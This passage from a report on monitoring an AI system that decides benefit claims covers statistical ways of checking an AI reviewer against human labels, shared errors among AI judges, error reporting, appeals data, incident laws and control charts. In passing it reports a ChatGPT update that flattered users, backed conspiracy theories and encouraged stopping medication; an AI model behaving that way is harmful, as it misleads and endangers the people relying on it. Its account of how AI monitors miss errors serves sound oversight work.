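Here f is the flagged share, n is the number of decisions the AI reviewed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong decisions that people have labelled. With n = 40,000, the first term is close to zero. The second makes up most of the sum because nearly all decisions are correct.

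If people have labelled 400 correct and 100 wrong decisions, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, which is worse than the 0.65 points the agency would get from 400 human reviews without the AI. Matching human review would take about 1,200 labelled correct decisions. The 100 wrong decisions are also hard to collect, since a random sample of 400 contains only about seven. Errors found by targeted review instead may be easier or harder for the AI to spot than typical ones.

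Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the judges' corrected results had a lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, though the strongest judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini achieved a lower variance after correction. The correction can still be useful when it doesn't reduce variance. In simulations with a judge of 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw count almost never did.

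### Combining human and AI judgements

Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample as the main evidence and the AI's verdicts to make it more precise. People review a random sample, and the AI reviews both that sample and all the other decisions. The estimate is

h + λ × (A − a),

where h is the share of sampled decisions that people judged wrong, a is the share of the same decisions that the AI flagged, A is the share it flagged among all the others, and λ controls how much the AI's verdicts count.

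Suppose people find 7 errors in a sample of 400 decisions (1.75%), while the AI flags 18 of the 400 (4.5%) and 4.3% of the decisions outside the sample. The sample has a slightly higher flag rate, so it probably also has a slightly higher error rate, and the estimate for all decisions should be a little below 1.75%.

The size of the adjustment depends on how strongly flags predict errors. About 31.6% of the decisions that the agency's AI flags are wrong, compared with 0.4% of those it clears, so each extra flag in the sample predicts about 0.31 more errors. Setting λ to 0.31 gives an estimated error rate of 1.75% + 0.31 × (4.3% − 4.5%), or about 1.69%.

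The AI's false alarms cause no bias because they affect A and a equally and cancel out. They do add noise, which is why λ matters. The next table compares the methods for the agency's 40,000 decisions.

| Method | Human reviews | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review alone | 400 | 0.65 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 400 | 0.90 |
| Combined, λ = 0.31 | 400 | 0.56 |
| AI count with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 500 (400 correct, 100 wrong) | 1.10 |

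Giving the AI's verdicts full weight makes the result worse than ignoring them. With the right weight (λ), the agency could use about 304 human reviews to get the precision of 400.

#### When this saves human labels

The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and AI verdicts, provided that the AI has reviewed many more cases than people have. For yes/no verdicts, the squared correlation is

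e(1 − e) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [f(1 − f)],

which for the agency is 0.24. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for every kind of decision, the saving would be about 16% for approvals and about half for refusals, where errors are more common. Roughly 160 reviewed refusals would then be as informative as the 325 needed to detect a rise in wrong refusals from 8% to 12%. The combination is therefore most valuable in the group where the agency most needs a precise figure.

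*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI reviewer agrees with people less often than the monitored system is right, no unbiased method can gain more from using the reviewer than from doubling the number of human labels. This limit applies to the agency's overall figure, because its AI reviewer agrees with the reference answers 96.7% of the time and the system is right 98.3% of the time. In experiments on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot answers, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

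A supplier's claim that its AI reviewer agrees with experts 97% of the time is weak evidence that the reviewer can spot wrong decisions. A program that cleared every decision without reading it would agree with the experts 98.3% of the time but catch no errors. The agency should ask for the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity on the agency's own cases.

Results from machine translation suggest that combining human and software scores can give reliable estimates. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems on six datasets, using 20 to 200 texts scored by people and 800 scored only by software. Confidence intervals based on one language model's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals based on both human and software scores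 came close to 95% and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

The AI's verdicts can be less reliable on subjective questions. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. To address this, the researchers trained another model to predict where GPT-5.2 and people would agree, and used GPT-5.2's labels selectively.

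#### When it fails

Small samples are the most likely problem. The formulas assume a good estimate of λ, and the agency would have to estimate it from about seven wrong decisions. λ would change considerably depending on whether the AI flagged four of them or six. Gao and colleagues found that the usual statistical test can give too many false positives when few cases have human scores, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that in some practical settings the tuned method does harm and its intervals miss their stated coverage. An agency could combine several months of reviews to estimate λ, or fix it in advance from the shadow run.

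The human sample also has to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume selection doesn't depend on earlier results. If the agency adds files that reviewers picked because last week's cases looked suspicious, it needs either a method designed for that kind of selection or the weights from the previous section.

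Reusing old human labels is also risky. Suppose the agency labels a sample in January and reuses it until June. If the system's error rate has changed, prediction-powered inference can give a biased answer. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works after such a change, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

An AI judge's error rates may change with the model it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and calculated the judges' sensitivity + specificity − 1 on each model's answers. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

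| Subject | Judge | Marking Gemma 3 12B | Marking Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, the same judge marked one model far more accurately than the other. When Fiedler used one set of human labels to correct the results for both models, a comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The correction divides by the number in the table, which is low for a weak judge, so a small mismatch becomes a large error. A benefits agency faces the same problem when its supplier updates the system, because the old and new versions are in effect two different models. After each update, the agency should label new cases before it compares the two versions.

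Even recent labels are only as reliable as the reviewers who assign them. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers have already resolved their disagreements, so an agency whose reviewers agree with a kappa of 0.46 needs to improve its human review before it uses the results to correct an AI.

### Errors that the two models share

An AI reviewer is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have chosen that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than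 themselves, especially models from the same company.

Using a reviewer model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. It would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

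The same study gives a formula for how much independent evidence n judges provide when the average correlation between their errors is r:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues caution that these figures measure lost information and do not predict how accurate a vote will be. Combining leading and smaller models gave more independent evidence, but on these pairs the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

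It is unclear why the errors coincide. In this experiment, differences in question difficulty explained little of the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and lists unstated conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes. If the raters' disagreement is a cause, the reference answers for some of these "errors" would themselves be open to dispute.

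If the agency measures the AI reviewer's sensitivity on the monitored system's own mistakes, errors that the two share lower the measured sensitivity but do not invalidate the correction. The correction can fail if a new kind of shared error appears after the measurement. Suppose an update raises the agency's error rate from 1.7% to 2.5% because the system misreads a new payslip, and the reviewer misreads it too and flags none of the additional errors. The reviewer would flag 1,714 decisions instead of 1,724, and the corrected error rate would still be 1.7%.

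People have to look for such errors among the decisions that the AI reviewer cleared. In this example, the share of cleared decisions that are wrong rises from about 0.4% to 1.2%. The agency would have a good chance of noticing this rise if people reviewed roughly 550 randomly chosen cleared decisions. In a random sample of all decisions, where the error rate rises from 1.7% to 2.5%, they would have to review about 1,850. Rao and colleagues say that how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring in general is still an open question.

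## Collecting reports of errors from users, staff and developers

An error that the system, the AI reviewer and the monthly sample all miss may still be obvious to the person it affects. For example, an applicant knows she has only one job, even if the system treated her two payslips as coming from two employers. The agency therefore needs to make errors easy to report, and to learn from the reports without treating their number as an error rate.

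### The channels

Affected people report errors through appeals and complaints. They appeal to get a decision changed, while a complaint may concern only how the agency treated them, such as a late letter or a notice that gave no reason. If separate offices handle the two, a fault that causes both wrong refusals and confusing notices can look like two small problems. Both offices should enter their cases in the same database.

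Staff in effect report an error whenever they override the system. If a caseworker changes a proposed refusal to an approval, the software should automatically record the proposal, the change and the reason, because busy people tend to correct a mistake without reporting it. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at a large US hospital system sent about an AI scribe, a program that listens to appointments and writes the medical notes. The data covered 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025, and doctors commented on 467 of them. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never sent a comment. They may have had few problems, or they may have fixed the notes without telling anyone, and a log of their edits would help to show which.

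Override rates are ambiguous too. If caseworkers override 4% of proposed refusals one month and 2% the next, the system may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The agency can find out whether they are still checking by giving them closed cases that contain known errors, as it did before release.

Outside researchers and journalists find faults by testing a system with made-up cases or by collecting users' experiences. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to gather reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), the study found that YouTube's algorithm served a disproportionate share of these videos and that non-English speakers were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never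 disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result. An agency that wants such reports should name a contact, promise a reply by a fixed date, and state in writing that it will not take legal action against people who test its system in good faith.

The developer may hear about a fault from another customer before the agency's own applicants run into it. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about incidents among the difficulties that affect every kind of monitoring. The agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to tell it about faults found elsewhere. Laws described below also require some serious errors to be reported to a public authority.

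### What a report should contain

| Field | Who supplies it | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case number and date of the decision | Software, or the reporter | Finding the file |
| Version of the model, its instructions and its rules | Software | Checking whether the fault is still present |
| Documents and data as they stood at the time | Software | Repeating the decision |
| What is wrong, and what the answer should have been | Reporter | Directing the investigation |
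| Harm so far, and any approaching deadline | Reporter | Deciding how urgent the case is |
| The reporter's role, and whether the agency may contact them | Reporter | Asking questions, and counting people as well as messages |
| Other cases that may have the same problem | Reporter if known, otherwise the investigator | Finding repeating faults |

People who report errors should have to supply as little information as possible. An applicant can't be expected to know that the system has versions, and a long form will put off people who are short of time. If a complaint concerns an agent that exchanged several letters with an applicant, the software should attach the whole exchange, since each letter may look reasonable by itself.

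### From receipt to correction

The agency could handle each report in these steps.

1. Record when the report arrived and acknowledge it. Legal deadlines may run from the moment the organisation becomes aware of a problem.
2. Prevent further harm. If the report concerns an applicant with no other income, a caseworker looks at it the same day. If it concerns a debt, the agency pauses collection.
3. Have a qualified reviewer work out the reference answer without seeing the system's decision.
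4. Correct the decision if it was wrong.
5. Run the case again on the version that decided it, and trace the cause.
6. Search past decisions for other people with the same circumstances, and start a look-back review if the fault repeats.
7. Fix the fault, retest the system, and add the case to the set of difficult test cases.
8. Tell the reporter what the agency found, and record the outcome.

Correcting a decision satisfies the person who complained, but the system can still make the same error again. Michigan's appeal judges threw out MiDAS fraud findings one at a time for more than a year while the program kept producing them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database has a similar weakness. The bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of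 no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing them together.

Recording the outcome of each error report shows how the agency handled it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one way to do this for Hyperscribe, an AI scribe built into an electronic health record. Clinicians left just over a hundred comments between September and December 2025, and the project team linked each one to an investigation and sorted the results into six categories. These include cases where engineers changed the code or the model's instructions, cases where the system had worked as designed but the clinician expected something else, and complex problems that needed longer research, such as one patient's data contaminating another's. An agency should recheck any report it files under "working as designed", because the design itself may be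 wrong. MiDAS, for example, was designed to record fraud when a worker failed to reply.

### Why reports are not error rates

Of the month's 4,000 refusals, 320 are wrong and 3,680 are right. Suppose the agency receives appeals from 10% of the people it wrongly refuses and 5% of those it rightly refuses. That makes 32 + 184 = 216 appeals. If the appeals staff decide every case correctly, 32 succeed.

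Of the 216 appeals, 32 succeed. This 15% success rate is almost twice the true error rate for refusals, which is 8%. Yet the appeals uncover only 32 of the system's 680 errors, less than 5%, and none of the 360 wrong approvals, because nobody appeals against receiving a benefit.

The success rate is higher than the error rate because wrongly refused people are more likely to appeal. If e is the error rate for refusals, and a and b are the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, then

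success rate = e × a / [e × a + (1 − e) × b].

The success rate equals the error rate only if a and b are the same. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Situation | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 320 | 216 | 15% |
| Wrong refusals double | 640 | 232 | 28% |
| A clearer letter doubles both appeal rates | 320 | 432 | 15% |
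| Only 1% of rightly refused people appeal | 320 | 69 | 46% |

When wrong refusals double, the number of appeals rises by only 7%, because most appeals come from people whom the agency rightly refused. A manager who watched only that number would hardly notice the change, and might be alarmed when the clearer letter led to more appeals, although the system had not changed. The success rate of appeals is a better warning sign, but it also changes when people's habits change.

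The agency can estimate how many errors go unreported by checking how many of the wrong refusals in its random samples led to an appeal. Twelve monthly samples of 200 refusals each would contain about 192 wrong ones. If 19 of the wrongly refused applicants had appealed, the appeal rate would be about 10%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 15%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since some applicants would have appealed if the reviewers had not corrected the decision first. The agency should also compare the rate between groups where it has enough cases. If people who struggle with written English appeal wrong refusals half as often as others, appeals will make the system look fairer to them than it is.

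### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance provides appeal figures on a much larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. Their prior authorisation rules require a patient or doctor to get the insurer's approval before certain treatments. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the published figures combine human and automated denials, so they can't show how accurate the AI is.

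KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the latest figures: in 2025, the largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests, and 67% of appealed denials were overturned. The insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so if one reports that 0% of appeals succeeded, readers can't tell whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

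The latest overall figures on the share of denials that people appealed are from 2024 and appear in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds a federal inspector general's figures for three types of care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the product of the two middle columns.

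| Type of request | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials overturned on appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals over skilled nursing succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over long-term care hospitals. The gap was much smaller as a share of all denials, with 17% overturned for skilled nursing and 13% for long-term care hospitals, because a smaller share of skilled nursing denials was appealed. Comparing only success rates therefore exaggerates the difference that appeals can prove.

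The 2024 figures reveal little about the denials that nobody appealed. The share of all denials that would have been overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the unappealed denials would have been overturned, to 98%, if all of them would have been. Only a review of a random sample of the unappealed denials could narrow that range.

Even a successful appeal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, so the denial may have been correct given what the insurer had at the time. Insurers may also approve an appeal to avoid an independent review, since losing one can lower a plan's official quality rating. The apparent fall in the success rate from 80.7% to 67% is not good evidence of a change, because the 2025 figure covers only standard requests to the largest insurers and KFF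 weighted it by enrolment.

### Pooling reports to detect a pattern

Analysing many complaints together may show whether a fault is isolated, which a single complaint rarely does. Aggregated individual reporting is a proposed way to collect reports about one AI system from the people it affects, analyse them together as they arrive, and act when a pattern appears. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They take VAERS, the US system for reports of harm after vaccination, as their example. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often.

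*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The test flags a group when its share of the reports is more than β times its share of everyone the system dealt with. The administrator chooses β in advance.

Suppose seasonal workers make up 10% of the people the benefits agency refuses, and the agency sets β at 2. It wants to know whether they send more than 20% of complaints. In a simple version of the test, the agency keeps a score that starts at 1. Each complaint from a seasonal worker multiplies the score by 1.8, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If seasonal workers sent exactly 20% of complaints, the average multiplier would be

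0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1,

so the score would be like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The chance that such a score ever reaches 400 is at most 1 in 400, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the agency keeps scores for 20 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20 in 400, or 5%, however long it watches. This solves the problem with ordinary tests, where checking the results every week raises the chance of a false alarm.

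If 24 of the first 60 appeals come from seasonal workers, their score is 1.8^24 × 0.8^36, or about 434, and the agency investigates. At 216 appeals a month, the first 60 would arrive in a little over a week. The published version adjusts the multipliers as reports arrive, so it can raise the alarm sooner.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in their original order and tracked 29 groups defined by age and sex. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the value of β. The alarms would have come between late February and late April 2021, before studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for, although doctors had already begun to publish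 individual cases by then.

#### What can go wrong

An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, which doesn't necessarily mean that it is harmed more often. To conclude that it is, the agency has to assume a limit on how readily the group reports errors. If seasonal workers send at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual error as the average applicant, their risk of an error is at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times the average. But if a trade union helps them to appeal and they send twice as many reports per error, the lower limit is 2/2 = 1, and they may be at no greater risk than the average applicant. The agency can't tell from the reports which is true, but it could find out by reviewing a random sample of seasonal workers' refusals.

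A few active reporters can also create a pattern in the reports. In the hospital study, 17.2% of the safety-related comments were about sleep medicine, and most of these appear to have come from one specialist. An organised campaign might send another agency hundreds of identical complaints. Counting the different people behind the reports helps when one person sends many of them, but not when a campaign gets many people to complain.

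The test also cannot detect an update that doubles the error rate for every group, because each group's share of the complaints stays the same. Problems affecting small groups take longer to detect, and the agency has to define the groups and know their sizes beforehand. Even a good alarm won't reduce errors if the organisation that receives it is unwilling to act.

### What public incident databases can show

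Public incident databases collect cases from many systems and organisations. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news headlines about AI, and the MIT AI Risk Repository adds categories to entries from the AI Incident Database. Dai, Raji and colleagues observe that the entries are typically news events, often about misuse. One concerned police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. The complaint was that the police used the software at all, so the entry doesn't show how often it misidentified people.

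These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong. Before buying a system, the benefits agency could search them for failures of similar systems and turn those failures into test cases.

Incident databases can't show how often AI systems fail. Nobody knows how many decisions the recorded systems made in total, and one entry may cover a single accident or thousands of wrong fraud findings. A rise in entries could mean more failures, more use of AI or more press coverage. The agency's 3,840 wrong refusals a year might never appear, since few newspapers would cover an individual refusal. For the same reason, finding no entries about a supplier is weak evidence that its product works.

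### Legal duties to report

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, an incident is serious if the system causes, or may cause, death or serious harm to someone's health. Breaches of fundamental rights, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment also count.

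Both articles will apply later than many guides state. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the incident guidance was expected to apply. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The amendments postpone the rules in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

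Articles 72 and 73 are in chapter IX, so the postponement does not mention them. But the definition of a high-risk system is postponed, and the two articles have nothing to apply to without it. The law firm Pinsent Masons also listed monitoring and incident reporting among the delayed rules when the amendments were still provisional. The dates for Article 73 in the table below are based on the reading that it is delayed too, which affected organisations should confirm with their lawyers.

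| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
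| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
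| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and it may send an incomplete report first. Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both the model and the system.

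A European benefits agency that bought its system would be a "deployer" under the act. If it identified a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. One wrong refusal would probably not count as one, but a fault that made the system refuse disabled applicants more often might, as a violation of fundamental rights. The agency would probably discover such a fault only by analysing many cases together, so its duty to report depends in practice on how well it monitors the system.

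The two American laws would not cover the agency, because they concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. A developer whose model wrongly refused thousands of benefit claims would normally have nothing to report under either. None of these laws will produce error rates for ordinary automated decisions.

### Confidential reports and published results

Staff often know about errors first, including errors they helped to cause. A caseworker who confirmed a wrong refusal without reading the file is unlikely to report it if the report goes to her manager. To avoid this problem in American aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has pilots and other staff send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes details that identify them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but this does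 not cover crimes or accidents. The benefits agency could send staff reports to a team outside the management line and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report themselves.

Organisations need some reassurance too. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reporting an incident under the European Commission's template for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing.

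The main argument for publication is that an organisation can ignore reports that nobody else sees. In 2026, Medicare began using AI to evaluate prior authorisation requests for certain services under a programme called WISeR. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue the government for information about it. According to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026), the records the group obtained showed delays, denials and reports of patient harm. They don't establish how common the harm was, but without them a patient whose treatment was delayed would have had little reason to suspect that others had the same problem.

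Public complaints can also bring quick results. In April 2025, ChatGPT users posted examples of an updated model flattering them, supporting conspiracy theories and encouraging some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that this problem affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects a few hundred benefit applicants is unlikely to attract the same attention.

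Publishing the number of reports makes an office that encourages staff to speak up look worse than one that discourages them. It is better to keep the reporters' identities confidential and publish the confirmed faults, how many people each one affected, and how long the agency took to correct them. Similarly, California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law but requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

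It is still unclear whether publishing interim results would bring in more reports about AI systems, and Dai, Raji and colleagues list this as a question for research. Whether or not the agency publishes interim results, it should tell people when a fault has affected them, because they may have lost money and may still have time to appeal.

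## Watching the error rate over time

If the benefits agency's true error rate stays at 1.7%, its monthly random sample of 400 decisions will contain 6.8 errors on average, but anything from 2 to 12 is common. A manager who sees 5 errors in March and 10 in April may conclude that the error rate has doubled when it hasn't changed. At one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, an attendee complained that people who monitor AI systems ignore this kind of uncertainty. The agency needs to decide in advance how large a change must be before it stops attributing it to chance.

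### A control chart

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line for its normal value and limits that chance alone will rarely cross. The agency plots the share of sampled decisions that were wrong each month. The centre line is the baseline, p₀, and the upper limit is three standard errors above it:

p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = 0.017 + 3 × √(0.017 × 0.983/400) ≈ 0.036

The upper limit of 3.6% equals 14.4 errors in 400 decisions, so 15 or more errors raise an alarm. The lower limit would be below zero, so even a month with no errors can't prove that the system has improved.

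If the error rate hasn't changed, the chance of finding 15 or more errors in a month is about 0.4%, or one false alarm in roughly 20 years. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the textbook chance of crossing a three-standard-error limit as 0.135% on each side. The agency's figure is about three times as high because counts of rare errors don't follow the symmetrical bell curve behind the textbook figure, and unusually high counts are more common than that curve implies.

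The chart is much worse at detecting real changes. If the error rate doubles to 3.4%, the average sample contains 13.6 errors, which is still below the limit. The chance of an alarm is about 39% a month, so the agency will wait 2.6 months for one on average, with a 5% chance of waiting more than six. In 2.6 months the system will make almost 1,800 more wrong decisions than usual.

The agency should enter a value for the centre line. According to SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the software estimates the line from the data unless the user specifies a known value. If the estimate includes recent months, a slow deterioration will raise both the centre line and the limit. The agency also needs an accurate baseline, because if the true rate was 2.2% all along, a chart centred on 1.7% will give a false alarm about every two and a half years.

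Refusals need their own chart. With 200 refusals a month and a baseline error rate of 8%, the limit is 13.75%, so 28 errors trigger an alarm. If the share of refusals that are wrong doubles to 16%, this chart has about an 80% chance of raising an alarm in the first month. The same change raises the error rate for all decisions only from 1.7% to 2.5%, and a chart of that rate would have an 8% chance of detecting it.

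### Larger samples and cumulative sums

The agency can detect changes sooner by reviewing more decisions or by making better use of the ones it already reviews. An ordinary control chart treats each month separately, so five slightly bad months in a row raise no alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up each month's deviation from the expected error rate. SAS's *XCHART Statement* explains that each point on a CUSUM chart uses all the samples so far.

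In a simple version, the agency keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each month it adds the number of errors found and subtracts 9, which lies between the normal 6.8 and the higher counts it wants to catch. If the total falls below zero, the agency resets it to zero. If the total reaches 8, it raises an alarm. Suppose five monthly samples contain 7, 11, 12, 10 and 11 errors. The running totals are 0, 2, 5, 6 and 8, so the alarm comes in the fifth month, although no month came near 15 errors.

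| Method | Review hours per month | Average time between false alarms | Average wait if the rate rises to 2.5% | Average wait if it doubles to 3.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chart, 400 decisions, alarm at 15 errors | 200 | 20 years | 12 months | 2.6 months |
| Chart, 800 decisions, alarm at 25 errors | 400 | 26 years | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| Chart, 1,600 decisions, alarm at 43 errors | 800 | 29 years | 3 months | 1 month |
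| CUSUM, 400 decisions | 200 | 27 years | 7 months | 2.4 months |

The CUSUM detects a doubling of the error rate hardly faster than the ordinary chart. For the smaller rise, it speeds up detection almost as much as doubling the number of reviews would, without taking more of the reviewers' time. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends the method for gradual drift. The agency can run both charts on the same sample if it accepts slightly more false alarms.

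Reviewing 100 decisions a week instead of 400 a month takes the same amount of work and lets reviewers raise an alarm partway through the month. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's open questions. The best frequency probably depends on how much harm the system can do between checks.

The limits don't have to be set at three standard errors. The agency's threshold for investigating refusals, 11% in a sample of 200, will be crossed by chance about once every 20 months. That rate is acceptable if the first step is only to read more files, but too high if each alarm stops the system.

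### Why repeated checks produce false alarms

An analyst without a control chart might run an ordinary significance test each month and raise an alarm if a result at least as high as this month's would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For the agency, that means raising an alarm at 12 or more errors, which has a 4.3% chance of happening in a month when the underlying error rate hasn't changed. That risk is acceptable for a single test, but over twelve monthly tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%.

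Pooling all the results so far and retesting the total each month doesn't solve the problem. Successive totals share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, but with a two-sided test at the 5% level it still reaches about 19% after ten tests and 25% after twenty. If the agency kept testing indefinitely, a false alarm would be certain.

A sequential test is designed for repeated checking. The agency can use the same kind of score as in the test for groups that send too many complaints. To test whether the error rate has doubled from 1.7% to 3.4%, it multiplies the score by 0.034/0.017 = 2 for each wrong decision and by 0.966/0.983 ≈ 0.983 for each correct one. If the true rate is still 1.7%, the average multiplier is again 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the agency checks. If the error rate has already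 doubled when the test begins, the score reaches 20 after about 500 reviews on average.

However, a long good record makes this test slow to detect a rise in errors, because each month at the baseline typically cuts the score to less than an eighth of its previous value. If the error rate doubled after a year at the baseline, the score would need almost 11 months to reach 20. A CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, but it will eventually raise false alarms, at the rate in the table. The sequential test therefore suits a question with a definite starting point, such as whether last week's update made the system worse, and the CUSUM suits open-ended monitoring.

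Watching many figures at once produces more false alarms, just as checking one figure many times does. If the agency keeps a chart for each of 20 groups of applicants, and each chart has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm each month, it should expect about one false alarm a year.

### Changes in the cases and changes in the system

Even when the error rate has really risen, the system may be no worse than before. In the earlier example of straightforward and difficult applications, the overall rate can rise to 2.5% in two ways.

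| | Share of difficult applications | Error rate, straightforward | Error rate, difficult | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 20% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| More difficult cases | 30% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Worse system | 20% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 2.5% |

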